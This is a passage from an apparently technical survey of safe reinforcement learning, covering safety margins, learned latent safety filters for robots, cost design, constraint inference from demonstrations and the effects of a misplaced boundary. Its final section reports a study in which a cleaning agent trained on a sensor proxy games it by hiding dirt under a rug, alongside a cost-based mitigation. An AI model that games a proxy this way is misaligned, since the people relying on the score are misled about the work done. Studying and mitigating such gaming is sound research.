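The first test used a simulated car that steered between two round obstacles, guided by images and its heading. Without a filter, it avoided a collision in 41% of runs. The researchers trained two margins on the same labels, one in the old way and one with the slope penalty. Over 100 runs, the largest jump from one step to the next averaged 1.2 for the old margin and 0.17 for the new one.

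Overall accuracy was about the same, but the smoother margin led to slightly more failed states being classified as safe (1.0% of all states, up from 0.63%) and fewer safe states being classified as failed (0.6%, down from 2.5%).

The next table gives the average size of the filter's corrections to the steering, counting only the moments when it intervened.

| Margin | Switching filter | Gradual filter | Reduction | Runs without a collision |
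|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.5 | 1.3 | 13% | 97% with either filter |
| Smoother | 2.0 | 1.1 | 45% | 100% with either filter |

The 45% figure looks better partly because the switching filter made larger corrections with the smoother margin. Between the two gradual filters, the average correction was about 15% smaller with the smoother margin (1.1 instead of 1.3).

The researchers then had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The ordinary policy always spilled the sweets from the first position, always succeeded from the second, and usually spilled them from the third.

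| Filter | Margin | Spilled | Safe but didn't lift | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | smoother | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual | old | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual | smoother | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All the filters prevented spills, so the smoother margin made no measurable difference to safety. It more than doubled the success rate of the gradual filter, which stalled in most trials with the old margin. The switching filter stalled just as often with the smoother margin, so the arm needed both the smoother margin and the gradual filter to succeed.

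All the remaining stalls came from the third starting position, where LatentCBF succeeded in 40% of trials. The filter sometimes steered the arm into situations its ordinary policy hadn't learned to handle.

### Costs that stop at the boundary

Most benchmark costs in the previous section are zero for every acceptable state, so a robot a centimetre from a hazard gets the same cost as one on the far side of the room.

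In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found that standard methods couldn't remove a few remaining violations. Constrained policy optimization and PPO-Lagrangian both brought the average cost down to 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but neither reached zero when the budget was zero. A budget of −1 eliminated violations under constrained policy optimization but also removed much of the reward, and made no real difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

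The researchers then designed costs that also penalize approaching a hazard. In the table, dₜ is the distance to the nearest hazard at step t.

| Cost at step t | Constrained policy optimization | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| dₜ₋₁ − dₜ if positive, otherwise 0 | no violations, poor reward | almost none, good reward |
| dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, even if negative | violations remain | violations remain |
| 1 unless the robot moves away | no violations, very poor reward | almost none, very poor reward |

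The second cost fails because whatever is added as the robot approaches a hazard is subtracted as it leaves. Over a whole run, the cost adds up to the starting distance from the hazard minus the final distance. A robot can therefore drive straight through a hazard and still have a negative total if it finishes farther away than it began.

Since none of these costs worked well for both methods, He and colleagues had a program search for one that did. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that turned the robot's hazard-sensor readings into an extra cost, which the program added to the original. For each of 50 candidates, the program trained one robot with each method and measured how badly the robots broke the original rule. It kept the best tenth of the candidates, made random changes to their parameters and repeated the test. Once more than a tenth of the candidates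 produced robots with no violations, it chose among those candidates by how much reward their robots earned.

With the winning cost, both PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization reached zero violations in the search environment and in three others with a different task or type of obstacle. The cost also worked for a robot with car-like wheels. For a four-legged robot, it worked only with PPO-Lagrangian, because constrained policy optimization learned nothing useful there, with or without the extra cost. Rewards were lower with the extra cost than without it.

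The winning cost forms a ring around each hazard, much like a buffer an engineer might add by hand. He et al. also tried a hand-added buffer three times the normal size, which eliminated violations too, but the reward was much lower.

According to the formula in the paper's appendix, the original hazard cost already grew with depth inside the hazard, so the information the robots lacked was about the area outside it. Even after real violations had stopped, neither method brought the combined cost down to its budget of zero. Nothing therefore lowered PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight, which kept pushing the robots away from hazards.

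The search takes a lot of computation, at 100 training runs per generation, and the cost function it selects depends on the sensors and obstacles in one set of simulated tasks. A designer with a different robot would probably have to search again.

### Measuring violations that rarely happen

A yes-or-no signal also becomes noisier as the policy improves. If a policy breaks a limit in a fraction p of its runs, an estimate of p from N runs has a typical relative error of about 1/√(pN). With 100 runs, the error is about 70% of p when p is 2% and more than 300% when p is 0.1%. At 0.1%, nine out of ten batches of 100 runs contain no violation, so they give the program nothing to learn from.

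Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this problem by using the mean and spread of a cost that most runs incur to some degree, such as the energy a robot uses. By Cantelli's inequality, a total cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ reaches μ + x with probability at most σ²/(σ² + x²), for any x > 0. For this bound to guarantee a risk of at most 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The program can estimate the mean and standard deviation from ordinary runs, even if none of them breaks the limit.

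In three simulated tasks with a 2% limit, this method kept the average risk within the limit in 100%, 87% and 87% of its training runs. Constrained policy optimization with a yes-or-no signal did so in 0%, 0% and 7%. The method's reward was between a third and 70% as high, but the policies it was compared with mostly broke the limit. The inequality has to hold for every possible distribution of costs, so it is often far stricter than necessary. Tangri and Calliess also found that the common shortcut of assuming a bell curve underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 10,000 in two of the tasks.

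### Spreading one label over a whole run

Sometimes the only record of a failure is when a supervisor or an automatic monitor stopped the run. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, turn this single label into a cost for every step. They train a network to predict, from the steps so far, whether the run will end in a violation. The cost of a step is the amount by which it raises the prediction. They add any remaining difference from the true label to the last step's cost.

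Suppose a run ends in a violation, so its label is 1, and the predictions over its four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The costs are then 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.5, plus a correction of 0.1 at the end, which add up to the original label of 1. The third step now has a cost of 0.3, although nothing had gone wrong yet.

Every run keeps its original total, so every policy has the same expected total as before. The same policies therefore stay within the budget, and the same one is best. This holds even if the network's predictions are poor, because the correction on the last step restores the original total.

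The proof applies to undiscounted totals. With a discount factor, a cost counts for more the earlier it occurs. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 counts for about 0.61 at step 50 and 0.74 at step 30. A designer who discounts costs needs to allow for this when setting the budget.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of highway driving and of a robot arm reaching for a target. It reduced violations roughly fivefold. There was no statistically significant loss of reward on the highway, but the researchers used too few training runs to rule out a moderate one. The method was also more robust than competing methods when the researchers shifted stop labels by up to 15 steps or reversed the labels of 20% of the runs.

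The network learns which situations tend to come before a violation, but it doesn't learn which actions cause one. If drivers in the recordings usually brake just before a collision, the method could penalize braking.

### Learning from failures alone

A program that learns only from failures can end up treating everything as a failure. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the probability that a one-legged hopping robot would reach a target before falling. They scored failed states 0 and target states 1, and gave every other state the network's current estimate for the next state. They checked the results by simulating 4,000 runs from each test state.

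They then removed the target and trained the network on falls alone. It classified every state as unsafe, including the roughly 24% of test states that were safe, meaning that the robot had at least a 99% chance of staying upright. With the target included, the network had raised almost no false alarms.

The recursion produces this result because, without a target, the only fixed number in training is the 0 for failure, and every other state's estimate only has to match its successor's. An estimate of 0 everywhere satisfies both requirements. This is the same problem as the parked car with a value of −3.

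The target gives the network a second fixed number, but the designer has to define the target, and the method assumes that every run eventually reaches either the target or failure. A target is less necessary with a signed margin and the usual discounting, because every safe state pulls the value towards its own positive margin.

### What to choose, and what it costs

For a system small enough to solve exactly, any margin with the right signs yields the safe set. A physical quantity such as distance is still the better choice, because the controller can also use it to identify the milder of two unavoidable crashes.

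A designer who uses the discounted recursion should first estimate the largest number of steps, n, that can pass between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring. If margins range from −1 to 1 and the margin stays at 1 until failure, γ must be above 0.5^(1/n), which is about 0.986 for 50 steps and 0.9986 for 500. A higher γ makes learning slower. Giving failure a more negative score also increases the number of steps covered and makes the program more cautious about random events, but it creates a larger jump at the boundary, which makes the margin less suitable for a gradual filter.

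Clipping a distance is often a reasonable compromise. For the car, the designer could divide the distance by 5 and clip the result to between −1 and 1. Without discounting, the safety value changes in the same way. At 10 m/s, the safety value starts to fall below 1 when the car is 15 metres from the wall, 5 metres before it has to brake. A smaller divisor would leave the filter less room for gentle corrections. A larger divisor would make the margin flatter near the wall, so the same error in a learned value would move the boundary farther.

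Discounting each margin before taking the minimum makes sense when only the sign matters and failures come soon. It suits a switching filter better than a gradual one, because it ranks safe states only weakly or not at all.

If the measure is a cost and the aim is zero violations, some of the cost should begin outside the boundary. A simple buffer takes the least computation but often gives up the most reward. A search like the one by He and colleagues can recover some of that reward but needs many more training runs. When the only data are recordings with stop labels, redistribution is the natural choice, and the designer should check which steps receive the cost before training a policy on them.

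## Learning a margin from labels, images and demonstrations

Most of the margins so far use quantities that instruments can measure, such as distance, speed or glucose. The spilled bag of sweets is easy to recognise as a failure but hard to express as a formula, partly because the cameras can't see inside the bag. In such cases, researchers learn the margin from human judgement. People can label images as failures or not, or show the robot a picture of what to avoid. They can also demonstrate the task safely, and a program can then infer what they were avoiding.

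### From labelled images to a safety filter

Nakamura and colleagues call their method for the bag of sweets a *latent safety filter*. It starts with a *world model*, a network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change those numbers. To train it, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs with the arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled some sweets in the other 150. The training runs had to include spills because the filter can only protect against outcomes the world model can predict.

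People then label each recorded image as failed or not. They mark only failures that are already visible, such as sweets on the table, and don't have to judge whether a spill is coming.

Next, a small network called the classifier learns to turn a latent state z into a number m(z), which should be positive for safe images and negative for failed ones. Its training minimises a *hinge loss*:

loss = average over safe images of max{0, δ − m(z)} + average over failed images of max{0, δ + m(z)},

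where δ is a positive constant. Suppose δ is 1. A safe image that scores 0.4 adds 0.6 to its average, and one that scores 1 or more adds nothing. A failed image that scores 0.4 adds 1.4, and it stops adding to the loss only once its score falls to −1. Without δ, the network could give every image a score of zero and have no loss at all. The two averages are separate, so failed images carry as much weight as safe ones even when they are rare.

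The last stage solves the discounted recursion for the safety value, using m(z) as the margin and the world model to predict the next state. A reinforcement learning program does this entirely inside the world model, so the real arm doesn't spill any more sweets during this stage. In one test, each imagined run started from a recorded observation and lasted only 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from the data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) starts from the same set-up, although it deals with world models that predict wrongly.

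The result works as a switching filter, except that it checks the latent state predicted to follow the proposed action and switches to the safety policy at a small positive threshold instead of zero.

### Two tests in simulation

The first test used a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A simulated car moved at a constant 1 m/s and could only steer to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The filter received an overhead image and the car's heading. The simulator supplied the failure labels, so the test gives no evidence about human labelling. Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with the exact solution and with a second learned filter that was given the car's true position and margin.

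A *false safe* is a doomed state that the filter classifies as safe, and a *false unsafe* is a recoverable state that it classifies as unsafe. The table gives both as shares of all states.

| Filter's input | True safe | False safe | False unsafe | True unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 77.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 20.9% |
| Images | 75.9% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 21.7% |

The researchers summarise this with the F1 score, which combines the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct with the share of safe states that the filter recognises. It was 0.984 for the filter that used images and 0.987 for the other. These scores slightly overstate how well the filters work, because safe states are far more common and easier to classify correctly. Calculated for unsafe states from the same table, the scores are 0.948 and 0.957. However, the image filter made the more dangerous error, labelling an unsafe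 state safe, less often than the other filter did, in about one unsafe state in 70.

The researchers also started the car in 250 states from which the exact controller could avoid the obstacle. The safety policy that used images succeeded from 240 of them, and the one that knew the true position succeeded from 246.

They then retrained the world model on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. The new filter classified states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape, since nothing in its data showed that right turns were possible.

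In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip. The classifier didn't flag the failure until step 28, when they were down.

The ordinary policy had already trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over. Nakamura and colleagues ran it 50 times without a filter, with the latent safety filter, and with another filter called SQRL. SQRL used the same world model and classifier but estimated the discounted risk of a violation instead of the lowest margin, and intervened when that risk reached a threshold.

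| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Lowering SQRL's threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 prevented three more failures in 50 runs but left 33 more runs unfinished, so an engineer would have to find a usable setting by trial. The researchers report the latent safety filter at only one threshold, 0.4, so the comparison doesn't establish that it is easier to set. The filter failed in four fewer runs out of 50 than the better SQRL setting, a difference that could be chance. The evidence is clearer that it prevented failures without leaving any run unfinished.

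### The bag of sweets

For the real arm, the researchers labelled the images by hand. A person first steered the arm by remote control. The filter overrode the person's movement when they gripped the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply. It only slowed side-to-side movement, and it did not intervene when the person lifted the bag from the open end.

They then tested the same filter on two policies trained by imitation. The weaker one had learned from demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed, a grip that spills the contents of an open bag. Without the filter, it spilled sweets 11 times in 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled four times, and three of those times it lost a single sweet. The stronger policy had learned a good grip and dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without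 the filter, so the filter did little to obstruct a policy that was already safe.

Finally, the researchers replayed a movement known to cause a spill under conditions absent from the filter's training. The filter still prevented the spill when the bag was green or purple instead of red, and when a black cloth covered the table. It failed with bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer, though with one of them it began to intervene before the spill, too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the visual features represented the new bags as similar to the original, while the part of the world model that predicts motion had learned only how the original bag behaves. If so, relabelling images to retrain the classifier wouldn't help, because it wouldn't correct the motion predictions.

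### What the size of the output means

A bag lying flat and a bag with a sweet balanced on its lip are both labelled "not failed". The hinge loss is zero for both images once both outputs exceed δ, so the network may score either bag higher and training won't correct the order. The sign of m(z) gives the predicted class. Its size reflects how the network happened to separate the two classes of images, and isn't a distance, a probability or a measure of severity.

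People could in principle rate how close each image is to failure, but Nakamura and colleagues explain in their later work on smoother filters that this is far harder than saying whether an image shows a failure. The smoothing described in the previous section uses the same yes-or-no labels, so it adds no information about how close an image really is to failure.

Engineers can therefore rescale the output as they like. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a study of failures that the sensors may not show, uses tanh(0.1 × m(z)) as its margin to make training easier. An output of 1 becomes 0.10 and an output of 10 becomes 0.76, while zero stays at zero. The threshold at which a filter intervenes depends on the chosen scale. The arm's filter used 0.3, which doesn't correspond to any number of centimetres or sweets, and an engineer who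 retrains the classifier has to check the threshold again. Because the scale is arbitrary, taking the minimum of a classifier's output and a clearance in metres has the mixed-units problem described earlier, but the classifier's output has no unit to convert.

### Choosing the visual features

Many researchers build the encoder, which turns images into latent states, from a vision model that others have already trained on a large set of images. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared five sets of features from such models. Two came from DINOv2. One was a short summary of the whole image, and the other joined the features of every small patch.

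In the most relevant of their tasks, a humanoid robot puts an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. The simulator reported only whether contact had occurred, so the learned classifier had to serve as the margin, whereas the filters in the other tasks could use a true distance. The second column of the table gives the correlation between the classifier's output and the true labels, where 1 is perfect. The other columns give the average number of failed states per episode. A filter can evaluate an action directly, or predict the next state with the world model and evaluate that.

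| Features | Classifier correlation | Action judged directly | Next state predicted first | Features retrained, action judged directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 summary | 0.45 | 1.28 | 3.64 | 0.42 |
| DINOv2 patches | 0.77 | 3.52 | 1.86 | 4.62 |
| R3M | 0.51 | 1.88 | 8.14 | 0.44 |
| VC-1 | 0.46 | 4.76 | 4.62 | 1.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.45 | 5.40 | 3.74 | 5.30 |

Without any filter, the average was 4.98. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed how well each filter worked. The patch features gave by far the best classifier, but when the filter evaluated actions directly, they led to nearly three times as many failed states as the summary features. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the patches contain so many numbers that the safety value is hard to learn from them. The patches did allow accurate predictions of motion, so they worked better when the filter evaluated the predicted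 next state. R3M was the reverse, with features that showed danger well but supported poor predictions. When the filter used those predictions, it did worse than no filter.

Retraining the features together with the safety value reduced failures in 16 of 18 comparisons across three tasks. However, the world model no longer matches the changed features, so the filter can't use its predictions unless the world model is retrained too. The filters also became more cautious on a driving task. With retrained VC-1 features, failed states fell from 61 per episode to 19, but the car reached its goal in only 24% of episodes, while an unfiltered policy always reached it.

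Whatever the features, a filter can separate only those states that the encoder keeps apart. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that an encoder trained only to predict its own next latent state can discard information that matters for safety. If a safe state and an unsafe one then share a latent state, no classifier can tell them apart, and a filter strict enough to refuse one refuses both. They compared three uses of the safety labels: training a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, adding the labels to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. In a visual navigation task, the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions. (Readers who want to copy the hinge loss should take it from the original work on latent safety filters. Tabbara and colleagues print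 it with the safe and failed images exchanged, and the paper on smoother filters has a minimum where the maximum belongs.)

### Supplying the constraint as a picture

A trained classifier fixes the failure set. If a robot must keep sweets out of the left side of a table today and the right side tomorrow, someone has to label new images and compute a new safety value. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user show the robot an example image of the outcome to avoid instead. Their margin is

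margin = s* − similarity(current image, example image),

where the similarity runs from −1 to 1 and s* is the level at which two images count as showing the same failure. (The paper leaves out s* and puts the failure boundary at a threshold other than zero, which comes to the same thing.)

Agrawal and colleagues choose s* by collecting pairs of images that the user regards as the same failure and applying a statistical method called conformal prediction. With 99 such pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10%, they rank the pairs from most to least similar and set s* to the similarity of the 90th. A new pair drawn in the same way then has at least a 90% chance of being at least that similar. This guarantee covers only the margin, but they apply the same threshold to the learned safety value and assume that its errors are small.

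During training, the program picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as a possible constraint, so the safety value takes the example image as an input. This is like giving a network the track layout or obstacle positions.

Similarity between raw latent states predicted danger poorly, so the researchers added a *projector*, a small network that learns to give two images similar outputs when the things that matter are in similar places. They tested it with a simulated car like the one above, using 50 example images. For the filters with a fixed constraint, the only obstacle was in the centre.

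| Margin | Constraint | Doomed states called safe | Safe starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | fixed | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| Similarity with projector | fixed | 8.0% | 90.4% |
| Similarity with projector | any image | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| Similarity without projector | any image | 48% | 83.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues describe the adaptable filter as performing comparably to the fixed one. The last column supports this, but the adaptable filter labeled twice as many doomed states safe. The change from a classifier to a similarity score probably caused this increase, since the second row shows that accepting any image added almost nothing to it.

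The researchers compared AnySafe with three ordinary filters, each trained for one forbidden region, on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. Given an image of chocolates between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the new danger, but none of the fixed filters did.

The projector needs more than yes-or-no labels. It learned from true positions for the car and from image coordinates for the chocolates. AnySafe provides the measure of closeness that a classifier lacks, but only because someone could measure closeness during training. For a spill, a designer would first have to decide what makes two spills similar. The method has also only been shown to work with example images of a kind that the world model saw in training.

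### Learning from people who never fail

Labelled failures, such as images from a car hitting trees, can be too dangerous to collect, but there are plenty of recordings of people driving through forests without hitting any. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer the constraints behind such demonstrations. The usual reasoning is that if an expert wants to reach a goal quickly but takes a detour, something on the direct route must be forbidden.

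*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early example, looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats the problem as a game between two programs. One trains a policy to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows, and the other changes the constraint to penalise that policy as much as possible compared with the expert. They repeat this over many tasks because demonstrations of a single task show only the detours that task requires.

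In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under ideal conditions, the constraint learned from an expert's demonstrations is the unsafe set of the expert's vehicle, which is larger than the failure set (the trees themselves).

Their argument begins with two experts, one who must stay out of the failure set and one who must stay out of the whole unsafe set, which contains the failure set. The first expert must also stay out of the unsafe set, because every path from there leads to failure. Both therefore have the same policies available and the same best ones, so no one can tell from a recording which rule an expert was following.

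The proof then asks which of the two rules a learning program will settle on. It compares the states that the expert visits with those that an unconstrained learner visits. The ideal classifier's output is

log(how often the learner visits the state / how often the expert does),

which is infinite where the learner goes and the expert never does. If the expert behaves randomly enough to visit every safe state now and then, those places are exactly the unsafe set. With fewer demonstrations, the program can also mark safe states as forbidden just because nobody happened to go there.

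In the car and wall example, a careful driver travelling at 10 m/s, with brakes that slow the car at 5 m/s², always stays at least 10 metres from the wall. A program that learns from this driver will put the boundary for that speed at 10 metres, although failure occurs only when the distance reaches zero.

Qadri and colleagues checked the result with two simulated vehicles steering around a circular obstacle, one agile and one with less than half its range of speed and steering control. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each vehicle and computed the exact unsafe sets on a grid. The learned constraints resembled these sets. The unsafe set was larger for the less agile vehicle and hardly bigger than the obstacle for the agile one. This may explain why earlier researchers, who often tested on agile systems, believed they were recovering the failure set.

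### Moving a learned constraint to another machine

An unsafe set depends on the machine, so a constraint learned from one driver's car may be wrong for another car. The result also depends on whether a filter takes the learned boundary as the last moment to brake, or the engineer treats the learned set as a failure set and solves the recursion again for the new car. The table gives the results for a speed of 10 m/s.

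| Driver's brakes (m/s²) | New car's brakes (m/s²) | Learned boundary | Distance the new car needs | Boundary used directly | Recursion solved again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 m | 10 m | correct | correct |
| 2.5 | 5 | 20 m | 10 m | brakes 10 m too early | brakes 10 m too early |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 m | 20 m | hits the wall at about 7 m/s | correct |

Moving a constraint from a clumsy machine to an agile one keeps the agile machine from using some of its ability, even if the engineer solves again for the new machine. Moving a constraint from an agile machine to a clumsy one is dangerous if the engineer doesn't solve again.

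Qadri and colleagues analyse the case in which the engineer trains a new policy to avoid the learned set, which corresponds to the last column. They agree that a constraint learned from a clumsy machine makes an agile one too cautious, and that a constraint from a perfectly agile machine transfers without loss. They also expect excess caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile machine to a clumsy one, but the last row of the table is a counterexample. They show that the new machine will avoid at least its own unsafe set, but it may avoid exactly that set. This happens whenever the new machine can do nothing that the demonstrator's machine couldn't, because if the better machine can't avoid failure from a state, the worse one can't either.

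To recover the failure set itself, they propose collecting demonstrations on machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the sign convention used here, that means taking the maximum of the learned margins. They haven't tested this method. For cars that differ only in their brakes, the result would be the unsafe set of the car with the best brakes, so the method should gain more from machines with different strengths, such as one that brakes well and one that turns well. Earlier proofs similarly show that a learned reward can transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs and chooses which dynamics to demonstrate next to reduce the experts'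 work.

A designer can also restrict what the constraint may depend on. Suppose it can depend on the distance to the wall but not on speed. If some drivers creep right up to the wall, the recordings include every positive distance, so only the wall itself remains forbidden. Qadri and colleagues similarly recommend learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics. The designer then has to know beforehand which features those are.

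*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses safe recordings to build an explicit model of how the demonstrator's machine responds near the demonstrated paths. The program then generates small changes to those paths that would have earned more reward, and treats them as evidence of a constraint, since a good expert would otherwise have made them. It also applies the mathematical conditions for a best course of action, under which any unused opportunity for reward must be due to a constraint or to the limits of the machine. In simulation, this produced safer policies than existing methods that learn from recordings, without any unsafe data. Separating the machine's limits from the constraint should help when the designer knows the constraint's general form, such as a circle of unknown size. If the constraint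 can take any form, the argument about the two experts still applies, and the recordings fit the unsafe set and the failure set equally well.

Sometimes the demonstrator is a robot with a safety filter. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the filter's known structure to infer, from the robot's corrected actions, the constraint that caused the correction. Four-legged robots used this method to learn about hazards from each other's movements without exchanging messages.

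When engineers can write down the failure set, they can share the margin across machines and compute a separate safety value for each, instead of transferring an unsafe set. *CrossSafe* does this for five simulated two-armed robots. The margin is always the signed distance between an obstacle and the robot, including anything it is holding, and a single network estimates the safety value from the scene and the robot's geometry. Filters trained on four of the robots reduced the share of runs with a collision from 64.1% to 39.8% on those four, and to 49.8% on the fifth. Despite this average improvement, one robot collided more often with the filter than without it when it was the one left out of training, in 56.0% of runs instead of 51.6%. The network was also trained with a discount factor of 0.9, low enough that failures more than a few steps ahead have little effect on the safety value,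 which may explain some of the remaining collisions.

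## What happens when the boundary is in the wrong place

Suppose an engineer measures the car's distance to the wall from a sensor one metre behind the front of the bumper and forgets to subtract that metre. The margin is then one metre too large in every state. This error is much more serious at 2 metres from the wall than at 10 metres, where it hardly matters.

### How far an error spreads

Take any margin that is wrong by at most ε in every state. If we raised the true margin by ε everywhere, the lowest margin of every run would rise by ε, and so would the best of these, which is the safety value. Lowering the true margin by ε everywhere would lower the safety value by ε. The faulty margin lies between the two, so its safety value does too:

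|computed safety value − true safety value| ≤ ε.

The length of the run doesn't affect the error bound, because taking a minimum doesn't add up errors from different steps. The usual discounted recursion keeps the same bound, because the only other operation it uses is a weighted average. If costs are summed instead, an error of 0.01 at every step becomes an error of 10 after 1,000 steps, which is 40% of the usual benchmark budget of 25.

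The bound applies to the value, but the boundary can move much further. For the car, the computed value is d − v²/10 and the true value is d − 1 − v²/10. Setting each to zero gives the computed and true highest speeds from which the car can still stop.

| Measured distance (m) | Computed safe speed (m/s) | True safe speed (m/s) | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.0 | 19.7 | 1% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 5% |
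| 2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |

A driver who brakes at the last moment the computed value allows hits the wall at 3.2 m/s in all three cases. That is a small fraction of the original speed for the car that was doing 20 m/s, but most of it for the car at 2 metres.

An error in the safety value moves the boundary by roughly the error divided by the value's steepness. At 9.5 m/s the value falls by 1.9 for each extra metre per second, so an error of 1 shifts the boundary by about 0.5 m/s. At 3.2 m/s the value falls by only 0.63, and the same error shifts the boundary by 1.3 m/s. The theorem from Nakamura and colleagues limits how steep a safety value can be but allows it to be flat.

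In the worst case, a small error in the boundary changes the classification of a whole region. Imagine a robot that must leave a flooding room through a doorway with 5 centimetres to spare on each side. Every state in the room has a safety value of at most 5 centimetres, because every way out leads through the door. If the engineer overstates the robot's width enough to make all clearances 10 centimetres too small, all these values become negative, and the program treats failure as unavoidable from anywhere in the room.

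Errors in the model of how the system moves are a separate problem, because they can make the safety value wrong even when the margin is correct. If rain halves the car's braking and the program doesn't allow for it, the safety value is wrong by 10 metres at 10 m/s and by 40 metres at 20 m/s.

### How the mistakes show themselves

A threshold that is too loose lets harm happen while the margin is still positive. The car whose margin was calculated without its bumper always touches the wall at a recorded margin of 1 metre. Because that figure is constant, the engineer can use it to work out how far to move the threshold, provided somebody logs the margin at each accident.

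If the state lacks a variable, the records contain situations that look the same but end differently, like the two patients with a glucose reading of 110 and different amounts of insulin still to act. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give an extreme example. A simulated cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 metres either side of centre, and failure means leaving the track. The controller receives only the pole's angle and turning speed. The cart starts one run at rest in the centre and another 1.5 metres off centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. The controller receives identical numbers throughout both runs, but the carts leave the track at opposite ends, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8.

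A threshold that is too tight produces no accidents, so it is easy to mistake for a good one. But tasks go unfinished, and the filter is nearly always in control. At the extreme, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the safety value is negative everywhere and a switching filter never gives control back. For example, a rule against degraded states would have forbidden all of the emergency landings from 30 metres.

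Two further mistakes are harder to detect because the engineer's numbers can look fine while the harm continues. One is measuring the harm through a proxy that stops tracking it once a program starts to optimise the proxy. The other is relying on sensors that don't reveal a failure.

### A proxy with a known gap

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small test in which the gap between the proxy and the true objective is known exactly. A simulated cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one with a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time, or cover dirt with a rug. The true objective counts deliveries to the bin. The proxy is a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, including those where a rug covers the dirt.

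Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that always covered the dirt and one that always delivered it. Their sensor scores were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9, but they averaged 0 and 3.6 deliveries.

A neural network then trained for 500 episodes on the proxy, with some extra guidance towards the dirt and the bin. It never learned to deliver anything. Covering dirt takes one action, while delivery takes a sequence of actions that an untrained network rarely completes by chance.

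To fix this, Osei added a penalty of 1 each time the robot covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end of the episode. Osei then multiplied the penalty by a fixed weight of 2 and subtracted the result from the reward. The table compares one final run of each program.

| | Proxy only | Proxy with cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score at the end | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
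| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces picked up but not delivered | 0 | 1 |

In this environment the cost measures the gap exactly. Every piece of dirt that the robot deals with raises the sensor's score by 1, and the robot has then either delivered it, covered it or kept it. It follows that

rise in sensor score = deliveries + cost.

For the two runs this gives 2 = 0 + 2 and 3 = 2 + 1. If a designer ended every episode once the cost reached a limit K, the rise in the score could never exceed the deliveries by more than K. Osei proves this but didn't train a program with such a limit.

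(Some of the paper's figures don't agree. The grid starts with 20 clean cells, so a rise of 2 should end at 22 and not 23. The text also says that the repaired policy abandoned no dirt, although its own accounts include one abandoned piece.)

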